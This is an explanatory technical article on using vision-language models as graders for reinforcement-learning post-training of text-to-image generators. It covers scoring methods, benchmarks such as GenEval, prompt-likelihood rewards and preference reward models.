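# Vision-language models as reward signals for image generators: can a learned grader supply the ground truth?

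## What are the generator, the grader and the ground truth?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces pictures, a separate system gives each one a score, called the reward, and each update makes high-scoring pictures more probable. In much recent work, the scoring system is itself a trained neural network, called a grader. It is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text.

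Graders make mistakes, and the ground truth is the standard for judging whether a score is correct. For pictures, this standard is surprisingly hard to define, even with a prompt as simple as "three red cups left of a blue book".

### The generator

*An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, begins by observing that no single picture of a dog is the best one. Many would do, some better than others. The usual approach represents this range as a probability distribution over all possible images, which replaces the question of how good a picture is with how likely it is under the data. Generating a picture then means drawing a random sample from the distribution, given the prompt. Nobody can write the distribution down, so researchers use a finite set of images, often compiled from the public internet, to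 represent it.

Most current generators draw the sample by removing noise. In flow matching, now the dominant recipe, training takes a captioned image x₀ and a frame of pure random noise x₁ of the same size, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the direction from image to noise, x₁ − x₀. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the true direction, and training lowers it over a vast number of images, noise frames and values of t. (Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns back into pixels at the end.)

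To make a new picture, the sampler starts from fresh noise at t = 1, runs the network, takes a small step against the predicted direction, and repeats until t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that many experiments start from, takes 40 such steps by default. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the prediction at any point as aiming at the average of all the clean images consistent with the current noisy one. At the start, that average covers so many images that a single large step would produce a blur. Each small step reduces the range of images that are still consistent. Diffusion models, which predate flow models, work in much the same way, except that their usual samplers add a little fresh randomness at every step.

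The loss in this first stage has no term for the number of cups. A wrong count raises the loss only through the error it causes in the predicted direction, and only where captions mention numbers. Some properties rarely appear in captions, so users can't request them through a prompt.

### The grader

A VLM converts an image into a sequence of vectors, places them alongside the vectors for some text, and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. If the text is "Are the cups red?", the model assigns one probability to "yes" and another to "no". Developers can turn either the words the model outputs or the probabilities into a reward.

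A VLM learns what it can recognise from its training data, which again consists mostly of images with text from the web. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a large corpus of web images whose captions an earlier VLM helped rewrite, together with web documents and whole books in which text and pictures alternate. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) lists similar material from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its developers took candidate captions from the text around each image and used CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text fits an image, to select the best match. In both cases, learned models helped prepare the grader's training data. The STEP3-VL-10B corpus also contained a good deal of material for training the model to read text inside images.

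### One training step

The reinforcement learning stage repeats a short loop.

1. Draw a prompt, say "three red cups left of a blue book".
2. Generate a group of images from it, each from different random noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used groups of 24.
3. Give each image and the prompt to the grader and record the reward.
4. Subtract the group's mean reward from each image's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the image's group-relative advantage.
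5. Adjust the generator's weights so that images with a positive advantage become more probable and images with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose the group has four images, with rewards 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, and the deviations from it are −0.3, 0, 0 and +0.3. Their mean square is 0.045, so the standard deviation is about 0.212. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update pushes the generator away from the first image and towards the last, and the middle two have no effect.

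Subtracting the mean corrects for some prompts being easier than others. A score of 0.6 may be good for an image on a hard prompt but poor on an easy one. walkinglabs' open course chapter *RL Post-Training for Visual Generation Models* gives a short proof that subtracting a fixed amount per prompt doesn't change the average direction of the update and only makes the update less erratic.

Adding 0.3 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so a grader that is uniformly too generous does no harm. If all four rewards are equal, the prompt provides nothing to train on. For this reason, the Qwen team, which trained its image model against fine-tuned VLMs, dropped prompts on which the starting model's images all scored about the same (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*). The division also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 yield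 exactly the advantages of the example above, so when the images in a group are nearly equal, a small error by the grader moves the generator as much as a real difference would.

Step 5 is difficult because making an image more probable requires knowing its probability, which is intractable to compute exactly for a finished picture. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), a Berkeley paper that also tested an early VLM reward, avoids this problem by treating denoising as a series of decisions. Each decision produces the next, slightly cleaner image from the prompt, the time step and the current noisy image. The reward comes after the last step, and all earlier steps earn zero.

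Each single decision, unlike the whole picture, has a simple probability. The sampler computes a mean μ for the next image and adds Gaussian noise of known size σ. The log-probability of the image it actually drew is therefore, up to a constant,

−‖x − μ‖² / 2σ²

where x is the draw. Raising this number means moving μ towards the draw, and lowering it means moving μ away. The update multiplies each step's term by the advantage of the finished image and adds up the terms. For the image with advantage +1.41, every step on its route from noise becomes a little more probable. A limit on how far the probability of any step may profitably shift in one update keeps the process stable. The reward enters only as a number, so the grader can be a black box, and nobody has to work out how the score would respond to a change in one pixel.

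Flow models did not fit this scheme at first, because their generation is deterministic after the initial noise, which leaves no random choices for training to make more or less probable. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues added noise at every step and corrected the direction of movement so that the distribution of images at each moment stayed the same. They also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10 during training. The resulting images had drifting colours and smeared details, but comparisons within each group could still tell better images from worse ones, and training ran more than four times as fast.

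*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of the more than 200 papers that have followed since mid-2025, points out a remaining limitation of the basic method, which gives every step of a route the same advantage even though early steps settle the layout and late steps settle the detail. For example, an image with the right cups and an ugly tablecloth gets a single score for both.

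### The KL penalty

Nothing in the loop so far keeps the generator close to the starting model. If the grader gives high scores to some odd texture, training will teach the generator to produce it. Gaining reward through the grader's errors, without making the image better, is called reward hacking. The most common safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the divergence between the trained generator and the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With Gaussian steps, the divergence is easy to compute because it is proportional to the squared difference between the directions that the two models predict. The generator that maximises this objective is a reweighted version of the starting model and has an exact formula.

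In one Flow-GRPO experiment, the reward was a check on object counts, colours and positions. Runs with and without the penalty both reached 95% on that check, but image quality fell much further without the penalty. A separate model that rates image quality gave the starting model 4.07, the run with the penalty 4.01 and the run without it 2.77.

### GenEval

The check in that experiment comes from *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark that appears throughout this literature. *GenEval* has 553 prompts, written from fixed templates, that cover six tasks: a single object, two objects, a given number of objects from two to four, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given relative position, and two objects each with a given colour. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in the generated image. Simple rules then count the boxes and compare the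 positions of their centres. For colour, the software cuts the object out, greys the background and uses CLIP to classify the object under one of eleven colour names. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

GenEval compared these verdicts with 6,000 human annotations on 1,200 images. The software agreed with annotators 83% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. Where all five annotators of an image gave the same verdict, the software agreed with them 91% of the time. It often merges overlapping objects of the same kind into one box, misjudges the colour of objects with holes, and makes detection errors on clip art.

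The best open model that Ghosh and colleagues tested got 61% of images right. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 63% overall and only 24% on relative position before Flow-GRPO raised its overall score to 95%. By March 2026, *RAISE* (2026) reported 94% without further training of the generator, by using VLM feedback to refine images at the time of generation. These scores leave little room for improvement on the benchmark, though its templates never combine number, colour and position the way the prompt about the cups does. The Flow-GRPO score needs careful reading because the same detector and rules supplied the reward (with partial credit added) and marked the test. Although the test prompts were new to the generator, it had been trained on rewards with the same blind spots as the test.

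### Three senses of ground truth

GenEval tries to capture ground truth in the sense of whether an image meets the prompt. The image should show three red cups to the left of a blue book. Whether it does is a question about what is in the picture, and it usually has an answer. But annotators had 88% agreement on far simpler prompts, which suggests that some cases are unclear even here, such as when a cup is half out of the frame or a red is nearly orange.

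Suppose four images all meet the prompt, but one has soft window light and another looks like a catalogue photograph. Only people's choices can determine which is best, and people differ. Developers measure these preferences by having people vote between pairs of anonymous images, then convert the votes into a chess-style rating. Reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's rating from 1115 to 1193. A preference reward model is a grader trained to predict such choices. Ghosh and colleagues note that its single score mixes realism, beauty and faithfulness to the prompt.

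An image can also be accurate or inaccurate about the world. A cup's handle should join the cup at both ends, and shadows should fall away from the lamp, but the prompt doesn't mention these details and a voter in a hurry may miss them. When a prompt names something real, such as a particular bridge or the trace of a healthy heartbeat, its actual appearance doesn't depend on how people vote. The standards can conflict, since a picture of a dolphin riding a bicycle may be exactly what the user asked for and still be unrealistic.

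The walkinglabs course chapter describes an image that meets one standard but fails another, a beautiful glass corridor with two red umbrellas where the prompt asked for three. Xu and colleagues tested their model on a benchmark that scores such standards separately, each out of 100. After reinforcement learning, the model's scores rose by 1.6 points for alignment with the prompt, 1.6 for aesthetics and 4.3 for real-world fidelity. The scores came from another learned model, trained on more than 130,000 image-prompt pairs that 80 professional artists had labelled.

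Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code seldom runs into this regress. If a language model answers 391 to 17 × 23, one line of code can confirm it. Unit tests may be incomplete, but a program that passes them did return the required outputs. Images allow almost no checks of this kind. Software can measure an image's file size exactly, and Black and colleagues used it as a reward, but few users care about it. To check that an image contains three cups, software must first recognise a cup, and the programs that can do so learned it from data. GenEval's rule that the count must equal three is exact, but it is applied to a detector's estimate of the count.

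A VLM can grade a far wider range of prompts than GenEval's templates allow, but it does so without an exact rule. Like the generator, it gets its knowledge largely from captioned web images. How far, if at all, can a reward from such a model make a generator better at following prompts, pleasing people or depicting the world, rather than only better at earning the reward?

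## How does a vision-language model turn an image into a reward?

A VLM outputs probabilities for the next word, but reinforcement learning needs one number per image. Developers have tried several ways to get that number from a VLM. On the same generator, some of these rewards raise scores on outside benchmarks and others lower them. The most important property of a reward is how well it separates images generated from the same prompt, because the group-relative advantage keeps only the differences within a group.

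### Describing the image

The early VLM reward that Black and colleagues tested has two stages. LLaVA, an open VLM, receives the generated image with the question "what is happening in this image?" and writes a short description. A language model then measures how much of the prompt the description covers, using the recall form of BERTScore. This measure turns each word of both texts into a vector that depends on its context, finds the closest match in the description for every word of the prompt, and averages the similarities:

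r = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ similarity(prompt wordᵢ, description wordⱼ)

Here n is the number of words in the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "three red cups left of a blue book" and LLaVA writes "some red cups next to a book". The words "red", "cups" and "book" have close matches, but "three", "left" and "blue" have only loose ones.

The reward can't reflect details that the description omits. If an image shows exactly three cups to the left of a blue book but LLaVA writes "some red cups", the image gets little credit for the count. A wrong number also lowers the score only slightly, because words such as "two" and "three" appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. Black and colleagues point out that a small change in BERTScore can correspond to a large difference in relevance.

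Their simple prompts each described one of 45 animals doing one of three activities, and the images came to match the prompts much better. Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although the reward did not specify that style. Black and colleagues guess that the generator's training data may show animals washing dishes mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise the content of a simple cartoon more easily, in which case the style changed because of the grader.

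### Asking for a score

Having the VLM rate the match between image and prompt from 1 to 5, or from 0 to 10, and using that number as the reward seems simpler, but the rating can fail to distinguish a correct image from an incorrect one. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AlphaGRPO* on two images for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", only one of which had the arrangement right. Their grader, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, gave both images 0.848 after rescaling to a range of 0 to 1.

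Ties like this leave the generator nothing to learn from. Near-ties can do more damage. With fifteen 4s and one 5, dividing by the small standard deviation gives the 5 an advantage of about +3.87 and each 4 about −0.26. If the 5 was a grading error, the update pushes the generator strongly towards an image no better than the rest. Such errors are likely because a VLM usually samples its output words at random, so the same image can get a 4 one time and a 5 the next.

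In one experiment in *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), training Z-Image, an open image generator, on scores from Qwen3-VL-32B did not improve it. Gemini 3 Flash compared images from the trained and untrained generators on 2,000 long, detailed prompts. It chose the trained generator's image 28.0% of the time and the untrained generator's 31.3%, a net win rate of −3.3 points, and called the remaining 40.8% ties. The paper reports that the grader often gave every image in a group the same score, which would explain why training changed so little.

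In *Read It Back*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, a unified multimodal model (one that both interprets and generates images), on scores from 1 to 5. Its GenEval score fell from 84.0 to 77.7. On TIIF-Bench, which tests instruction following with a short and a long version of each prompt, its score fell from 75.2 to 67.5 on the short prompts and from 78.6 to 76.0 on the long ones. Ties alone can't cause this decline, because a tied group leaves the generator unchanged, so some of the scores must have ranked images wrongly.

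Developers can easily fix part of this problem by averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the VLM assigns to each. The reward is then r = Σₖ k·P(k), where P(k) is the probability of rating k. Q-Align, a VLM trained on human ratings, does this with its rating levels. Unlike a single written rating, this average is continuous and doesn't depend on which rating the VLM happens to sample.

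### The probability of "yes"

With only two possible answers, the same idea becomes simpler still. The grader receives the image and a question, and the reward is the probability it assigns to one word:

r = P("yes" | image, "Does this figure show three red cups left of a blue book?")

Huang and Wu's team asked a VLM "Does the tree partially hide the bench?" about the pair of bench images. The wrong image scored 0.592 and the right one 0.914. The same VLM had given both images 0.848.

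That question, however, was about only the one point on which the images differed. When Huang and Zhang's team trained BAGEL with one question about the whole prompt, its GenEval score fell from 84.0 to 83.1, while its TIIF-Bench score rose to 77.4 on short prompts and 78.9 on long ones. These results are poor for a method that separates right from wrong so clearly in an example.

A vision-language model can be good at choosing the right caption for an image and still be bad at ranking images for the same caption. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image with two candidate captions and checked which caption got the higher probability of "yes" to "Is this a good image of". The model chose correctly 97.0% of the time on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, and 83.4% on Winoground, where both captions name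 the same things in different arrangements. When asked, without further training, to predict which of two images people had preferred, it was right only 56.6% of the time. Chance is 50% on all three tests. The caption tests hold the image fixed and vary the text, while reinforcement learning holds the text fixed and varies the image. Images in a group differ in lighting, style and small faults as well as in content, and any of these may shift the probability of "yes".

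The wording of a question also affects the answer. When BAGEL was asked whether one of its images contained mistakes, it approved the image despite an impossible shadow. When told that there were mistakes and asked to find them, it described the shadow correctly. Subtracting the group mean removes a bias towards "yes" that is equal for all images. But a bias that pushes every probability close to 1 does harm, because the remaining differences between images may be mostly noise.

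### Many small questions

AlphaGRPO computes its reward, the Decompositional Verifiable Reward (DVReward), by asking the grader a series of specific questions about each image. A language model writes these questions once, before training, by splitting the prompt into questions about one visible thing each. Some cover meaning, such as whether an object is present, what colour it is and where it stands. Others cover quality, such as whether shapes are complete and textures convincing. The language model is instructed to turn abstract properties into visible evidence, so for a cup of hot coffee it writes a question about whether steam is rising.

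For each question, the grader's probabilities for the two answers give a score:

v = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The reward is the geometric mean of the average score on the meaning questions and the average score on the quality questions:

r = √(v̄_meaning · v̄_quality)

The reward is the product of the two averages, so a quality average near zero pulls the reward towards zero even when the match is perfect.

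If a good image scores 0.9 on each of six meaning questions about the cups and the book, and its quality average is 0.8, its reward is √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. An image with only two cups might score 0.2 on the count and 0.9 on everything else, giving it a meaning average of 0.78 and a reward of about 0.79. With 20 questions, the same mistake would lower the reward only to 0.83. Normalising within the group widens the gap again, but it amplifies noise from the other 19 answers by the same factor. DVReward also depends on which questions the language model writes. If none of them covers the book's colour, a green book would not lower the reward.

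Keeping the probabilities helps somewhat. When Huang and colleagues replaced each v with a 1 or 0 in a test on BAGEL, the GenEval score ended where it started, at 84.0, compared with 85.1 when they kept the probabilities. The two versions scored nearly the same on TIIF-Bench. Removing the quality questions lowered the TIIF-Bench scores by about two points and hardly changed the GenEval score.

DVReward was also compared with the holistic 0-to-10 scoring on two generators, using the same VLM for both methods. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval rose from 79.8 to 82.9 with the scoring and to 86.0 with DVReward. On BAGEL, the scoring lowered GenEval to 81.7. So holistic scoring isn't always harmful, but it was the weaker reward for GenEval on both generators.

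### The probability of the prompt

Two papers from 2026 dispense with questions about correctness altogether. They show the grader the generated image and compute how probable the original prompt is as a text to go with it. The *Read It Back* paper calls this reward SpectraReward. With x for the image and c₁ … cₙ for the words or word fragments of the prompt, both use essentially this formula:

r(x, c) = (1/n) · Σₜ log p(cₜ | c₁ … cₜ₋₁, x)

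The grader receives the image and the full prompt in a single pass and generates no text. At each position, the software reads the probability the grader gives to the prompt's next word. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words rather than from its own guesses. The computation isn't random, so the same image always gets the same reward. PromptEcho puts the request "Describe this image in detail." before the prompt. SpectraReward usually adds no request and leaves out the marker that ends the text, because that marker's probability has little to do with the image.

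The grader might give the word "three" a probability of 0.6 if the image shows three cups and 0.1 if it shows five. The logarithms are −0.51 and −2.30, so in a ten-word prompt the wrong count lowers the average log-probability by about 0.18. Huang and colleagues checked that the probability drops at the word the image gets wrong. For a prompt about two cats, an image with five cats mainly lowered the probability of "Two". When a chair replaced a guitar, the probability of "guitar" dropped sharply.

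An obvious objection is that some prompts are simply easier to predict than others. "A dog on a sofa" is a likely English phrase with or without a picture, and "a sofa on a dog" is not. The formula mixes this language prior with the information from the image, as one can see by splitting the log-probability of the whole prompt:

log p(c | x) = log p(c) + log [p(c | x) / p(c)]

The first term, log p(c), is the prior, the log-probability of the text without any image. The second is the amount by which this particular image raises or lowers it. All images in a group share the same prompt and therefore the same prior, which cancels out of the advantages. Suppose an ordinary prompt yields rewards of −2.2, −2.1, −2.1 and −2.0, and a strange one yields −4.2, −4.1, −4.1 and −4.0. Both groups have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. For this reason, Huang and colleagues did not subtract the prior.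 The prior cancels only within a group, so a reward of −4.0 on one prompt can't be compared with −2.0 on another.

PromptEcho compares this reward directly with scoring, using Qwen3-VL-32B as the grader and Z-Image as the generator in both runs. On the 2,000 detailed prompts where scoring had ended 3.3 points behind the untrained generator, prompt likelihood finished 26.8 points ahead, with 61.5% wins and 34.7% losses. GenEval rose from 75% to 82%, compared with 76% for scoring. The largest gains were in giving each object its own colour (59% to 73%), relative position (41% to 52%) and counting (75% to 85%). A second generator, QwenImage-2512, gained 16.2 points in net win rate and rose from 74% to 79% on GenEval. The 2,000 prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, so the outside benchmarks are better evidence of general improvement, and the gains there were smaller. On DPG-Bench,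 which uses long prompts, QwenImage-2512 rose only from 87.3 to 87.5.

The experiments on BAGEL allow a wider comparison:

| Reward used to train BAGEL | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| P(yes) for the whole prompt | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| DVReward | 88.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Prompt likelihood, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as grader | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
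| Prompt likelihood, BAGEL as its own grader | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

The headline figure of 89.5 comes from a run in which BAGEL graded its own images. With an external grader, prompt likelihood reached 88.3, still far above the results for the 1-to-5 score and the single question.

Most of prompt likelihood's lead over DVReward on GenEval came from the training algorithm. AlphaGRPO had reported about 85 for DVReward using a different algorithm. When Huang and colleagues trained with DVReward using the algorithm they used for SpectraReward, which weights the ordinary flow-matching loss by each image's advantage, the score rose to 88.0. Prompt likelihood still leads by one or two points on TIIF-Bench, and it needs one pass through the grader per image, while DVReward needs one for every question.

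Huang and colleagues also compared prompt likelihood with the GenEval check itself as a reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training on the check, the narrower reward, produced a higher GenEval score (92.8 versus 85.7) but taught the generator less about following prompts in general. The generator scored lower on every other benchmark, including long TIIF-Bench prompts (75.3 versus 84.6) and GenEval 2, a newer and harder version of GenEval (23.7 versus 30.6).

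However, absolute scores for the same model differ between papers. The untrained Z-Image scores 75% on GenEval in PromptEcho and 82% in *Read It Back*. Differences in how the test prompts are prepared may explain the gap. For BAGEL, Huang and colleagues first had a language model rewrite the prompts, which raises scores.

The likelihood barely reflects details that the prompt leaves out. "Hot coffee" implies steam, but no word of the prompt becomes much less probable if the steam is missing. DVReward works better here because it includes a question about steam. The likelihood formula also doesn't measure beauty or safety. Long prompts again dilute errors, because one wrong word counts for only 1/n of the average. Huang and colleagues tried rescaling each word's contribution before averaging and found no consistent benefit.

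PromptEcho's version is easy to adapt to other tasks by changing the opening request. For a generator of shopping posters, Liu and colleagues asked the grader to list all the designed text in the image and computed the probability of the correct list. The share of posters with every character right rose from 68% to 75%. They expect the method to work less well where the VLM lacks the necessary skill, such as spotting subtle errors in lettering. They also note that a single pass doesn't use a VLM's ability to reason step by step.

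### Does a larger grader give a better reward?

If the reward comes from what a VLM already knows, a stronger VLM should give a better reward. Liu and colleagues draw this conclusion from a comparison on Z-Image, where the net win rate was +26.8 points with a 32-billion-parameter grader and +18.3 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger grader also led to higher scores on GenEval (82% to 77%), DPG-Bench and the long TIIF-Bench prompts, while the smaller one was slightly ahead on the short TIIF-Bench prompts (89.1 to 88.5).

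On BAGEL, the trend reverses at the top:

| Grader for BAGEL | Parameters in total | Parameters active per word | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |

The largest grader came last on all three measures. In other model families, scores did not rise consistently with grader size either. Enlarging the Gemma 3 grader from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised the GenEval score from 83.6 to 87.5 but lowered both TIIF-Bench scores. Enlarging the InternVL3.5 grader from 8 to 14 billion barely changed the GenEval score and lowered the short TIIF-Bench score by about two points.

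Huang and colleagues suggest that large VLMs use more of their capacity for advanced reasoning and following instructions, while the plain captioning ability that prompt likelihood relies on levels off at a moderate size. They present this as a hypothesis and did not measure the graders' captioning ability. It fits one result, in which a pretrained-only version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters beat the instruction-tuned version on GenEval (88.7 to 87.5) and on short TIIF-Bench prompts, and tied on long ones. Their other explanation, also a hypothesis, is that a grader works best when it processes images the way the generator does. They infer this from BAGEL's success at grading itself. Liu and colleagues instead think a larger VLM gives a more precise signal, but they base this on two graders.

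The two findings conflict less than they first appear to. PromptEcho tested no grader above 32 billion parameters, and both papers find that larger Qwen graders do better up to about 30 billion. But total parameter count is an unreliable measure of size, because the 30-billion model in the BAGEL experiments is a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each word. It has the fewest active parameters of the three graders, and when they are ordered by that count, GenEval scores fall steadily as the grader grows. The gaps are small, though, since 1.5 points on GenEval's 553 prompts is about eight prompts.

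PromptEcho's comparison of its 32-billion and 8-billion-parameter graders has a confound, because the larger one, Qwen3-VL-32B, also wrote the training prompts. Liu and colleagues say that the grader and the prompt writer should be the same model, since each VLM has its own style of description. Some of the larger grader's advantage may therefore come from scoring text it wrote.

### Training the grader on people's choices

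None of the rewards so far involves training the grader for its job. A preference reward model does, using pairs of images for the same prompt in which a person has marked the better one. Developers usually replace the VLM's word output with a small added layer, the reward head, which turns the network's internal state into a single number r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from 1952, converts two such numbers into the probability that people prefer image x_w over image x_l:

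P(x_w preferred | c) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 about 73% and a difference of 2 about 88%. Training minimises −log P over all the pairs, which pushes the preferred image's number up and the other's down. Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction, as it does in the group-relative advantage.

In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a grader on a small VLM with 4.2 billion parameters. They argue that pairs of images suit this approach better than rating words, because people can often pick the better of two images that they would rate the same. In most VLMs the image comes before the text, so the image's vectors can't depend on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the reward head a direct connection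 to the image. On a benchmark of image pairs, the connection raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.1% for visual faults and from 39.7% to 55.2% for safety, but lowered it from 68.2% to 66.1% for how well the image matches the prompt.

A more serious problem is that training a VLM to predict people's preferences can make it less accurate on other tests. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM that its developers trained on more than a million pairs to create it. Accuracy at predicting people's choices on one standard dataset rose from 56.6% to 66.8%, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 66.9% on Winoground, from 97.0% to 85.9% on WhatsUp, and from 70.5% to 62.7% on one counting test. Older preference reward models such as PickScore and ImageReward, which build on smaller networks, were close to chance on several of these tests.

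This loss shows up in training. When AlphaGRPO used HPSv3 as the reward to train BAGEL, the TIIF-Bench score rose from 75.2 to 78.5 on short prompts but fell from 78.6 to 77.1 on long ones, and the GenEval score fell from 84.0 to 83.4. UnifiedReward, another VLM trained on preferences, produced the same pattern.

Su and colleagues trace the loss to the data. One can split the reward into the general appeal of an image, a(x), and its match with the prompt, s(x, c):

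r(x, c) = a(x) + s(x, c)

The images in an ordinary pair differ in both parts, so a grader can predict many choices from appeal alone, without checking how many cups there are. Su and colleagues tried updating fewer weights and blending the trained grader with the original VLM, but neither of these gentler methods was good at preserving the abilities otherwise lost in training. Training the VLM's probability of answering "yes" on the pairs, instead of adding a reward head, preserved most of those abilities, but the resulting grader predicted choices about two points less accurately.

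Their remedy is to pair captions instead of images. Each CrossPair consists of one image with a correct caption and a wrong one, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". Since the image is the same for both captions, a(x) cancels, and only s can lower the loss. They added about 37,000 such pairs, converted from existing visual question datasets, to 120,000 ordinary ones. The resulting grader predicted people's choices 66.3% of the time, about as well as HPSv3, and kept far more of its visual understanding. When used to pick the best of 50 images from the generator FLUX.1 Schnell, it reached 78.1% on GenEval, compared with 75.7% for the next-best grader.

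### Passing gradients through the grader

In all these methods the generator learns only a number for each finished image. A VLM is a differentiable network, though, so software can also compute how the probability of an answer would respond to a small change in every pixel. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) uses this gradient directly. The loss for an image x, a question and the desired answer is

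L = −log P(answer | x, question)

with the terms added up if the answer has several words. The gradient runs backwards through the VLM, whose weights stay fixed, into the image and on into the generator, where it adjusts a small set of added weights.

A VLM can't interpret a half-denoised image well, so the method first estimates the clean one. In flow matching, subtracting t times the direction x₁ − x₀ from the noisy mixture xₜ leaves exactly the clean image x₀. The method uses the generator's predicted direction instead of the true one to estimate the final image in one step, and the VLM grades that estimate.

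Every pixel gets its own signal, so learning is fast, taking at most three minutes on a single processor for one prompt and question. On a benchmark of common-sense details that the prompt leaves out, such as a pen looking bent in a glass of water, this training raised the share of images FLUX.1 Schnell got right from 24.4% to 44.5%. Having GPT-4o write those details into the prompt instead gave 50.7%, and doing both gave 62.0%. GPT-4o also wrote the grader's questions and judged the final images, so the knowledge came partly from outside the VLM. The added weights are specific to one prompt and question, unlike those of a generator trained on thousands of prompts, though in one example they carried over to new scenes.

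The method needs access to the grader's internal weights, which rules out VLMs available only through an online service. It also gives the generator detailed directions for raising the probability of "yes" in any way, including unintended ones. In one experiment, the researchers drew a red line under a cartoon to show how thick its outlines should be and asked the VLM whether the thickness matched. The outlines changed thickness but also turned red.

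## Where does the ground truth come from when both models are learned?

A trained network computes every reward described so far, so whatever makes a reward informative must already be in the network or the prompts. It can come from text that people wrote about images, people's ratings of images, the prompt, reference images, and instruments such as text readers and object detectors. These sources support different senses of ground truth, and most rewards draw on several.

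### One caption's route through PromptEcho

Liu and colleagues built the training data for PromptEcho, the prompt-likelihood reward, from an internal collection of about 100,000 images. Qwen3-VL-32B captioned each image, usually in 200 to 400 English words, in response to the prompt "Describe this image in detail." Training used only the captions. The generator made eight images for each caption, and the same frozen VLM computed the reward.

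Suppose an image in the collection shows four red cups beside a blue book, and the VLM captions it "three red cups". The caption is wrong, but it still works as a prompt, because someone might ask for three cups and nobody will compare the generated image with the original. The same mistake is more harmful when the VLM grades generated images. If it tends to count four cups as three, an image with four cups earns a high reward for the prompt "three red cups", and the generator learns the wrong count.

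A consistent error in naming is harder to catch. If the VLM called every cormorant a heron, its captions would ask for herons and its rewards would favour cormorants. The reward would rise, but a user who typed "heron" would get a cormorant. Using separate VLMs to write the captions and grade the images could expose the error if the two disagreed. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in the main test, comes from another developer and would expose such an error unless it made the same one. Qwen3.5-Plus, which judged the shopping posters, comes from the same developer as the grader.

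The original images determined the subjects of the prompts, including which objects appear together and how they are arranged, but were not used to judge the generated images. Any detail the captions left out, such as the exact curve of a handle or the direction of a shadow, was therefore lost. People selected the collection and wrote the request, but they labelled nothing. The grader wrote every prompt and assessed every generated image. It learned to do both from its own training data, which contains most of the human contribution.

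### Does the grader pass on what people wrote?

On one view, the ground truth comes indirectly from people. People described images, the VLM learned from their descriptions, and the generator learns from the VLM's rewards. The early Qwen models fit this view well. *Qwen-VL* (2023) lists 19.7 million captioned images for one stage of training. Some came from web collections such as LAION, where the captions are text that website authors attached to their pictures, and some from COCO, for which paid annotators wrote captions.

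Captions like these teach a model what words refer to, so they support the first sense of ground truth, whether an image meets its prompt. Captions that name a particular bridge or bird also contain facts about the world. Captions in general contain much less information about people's preferences, because they rarely note that another picture of the same thing would look better.

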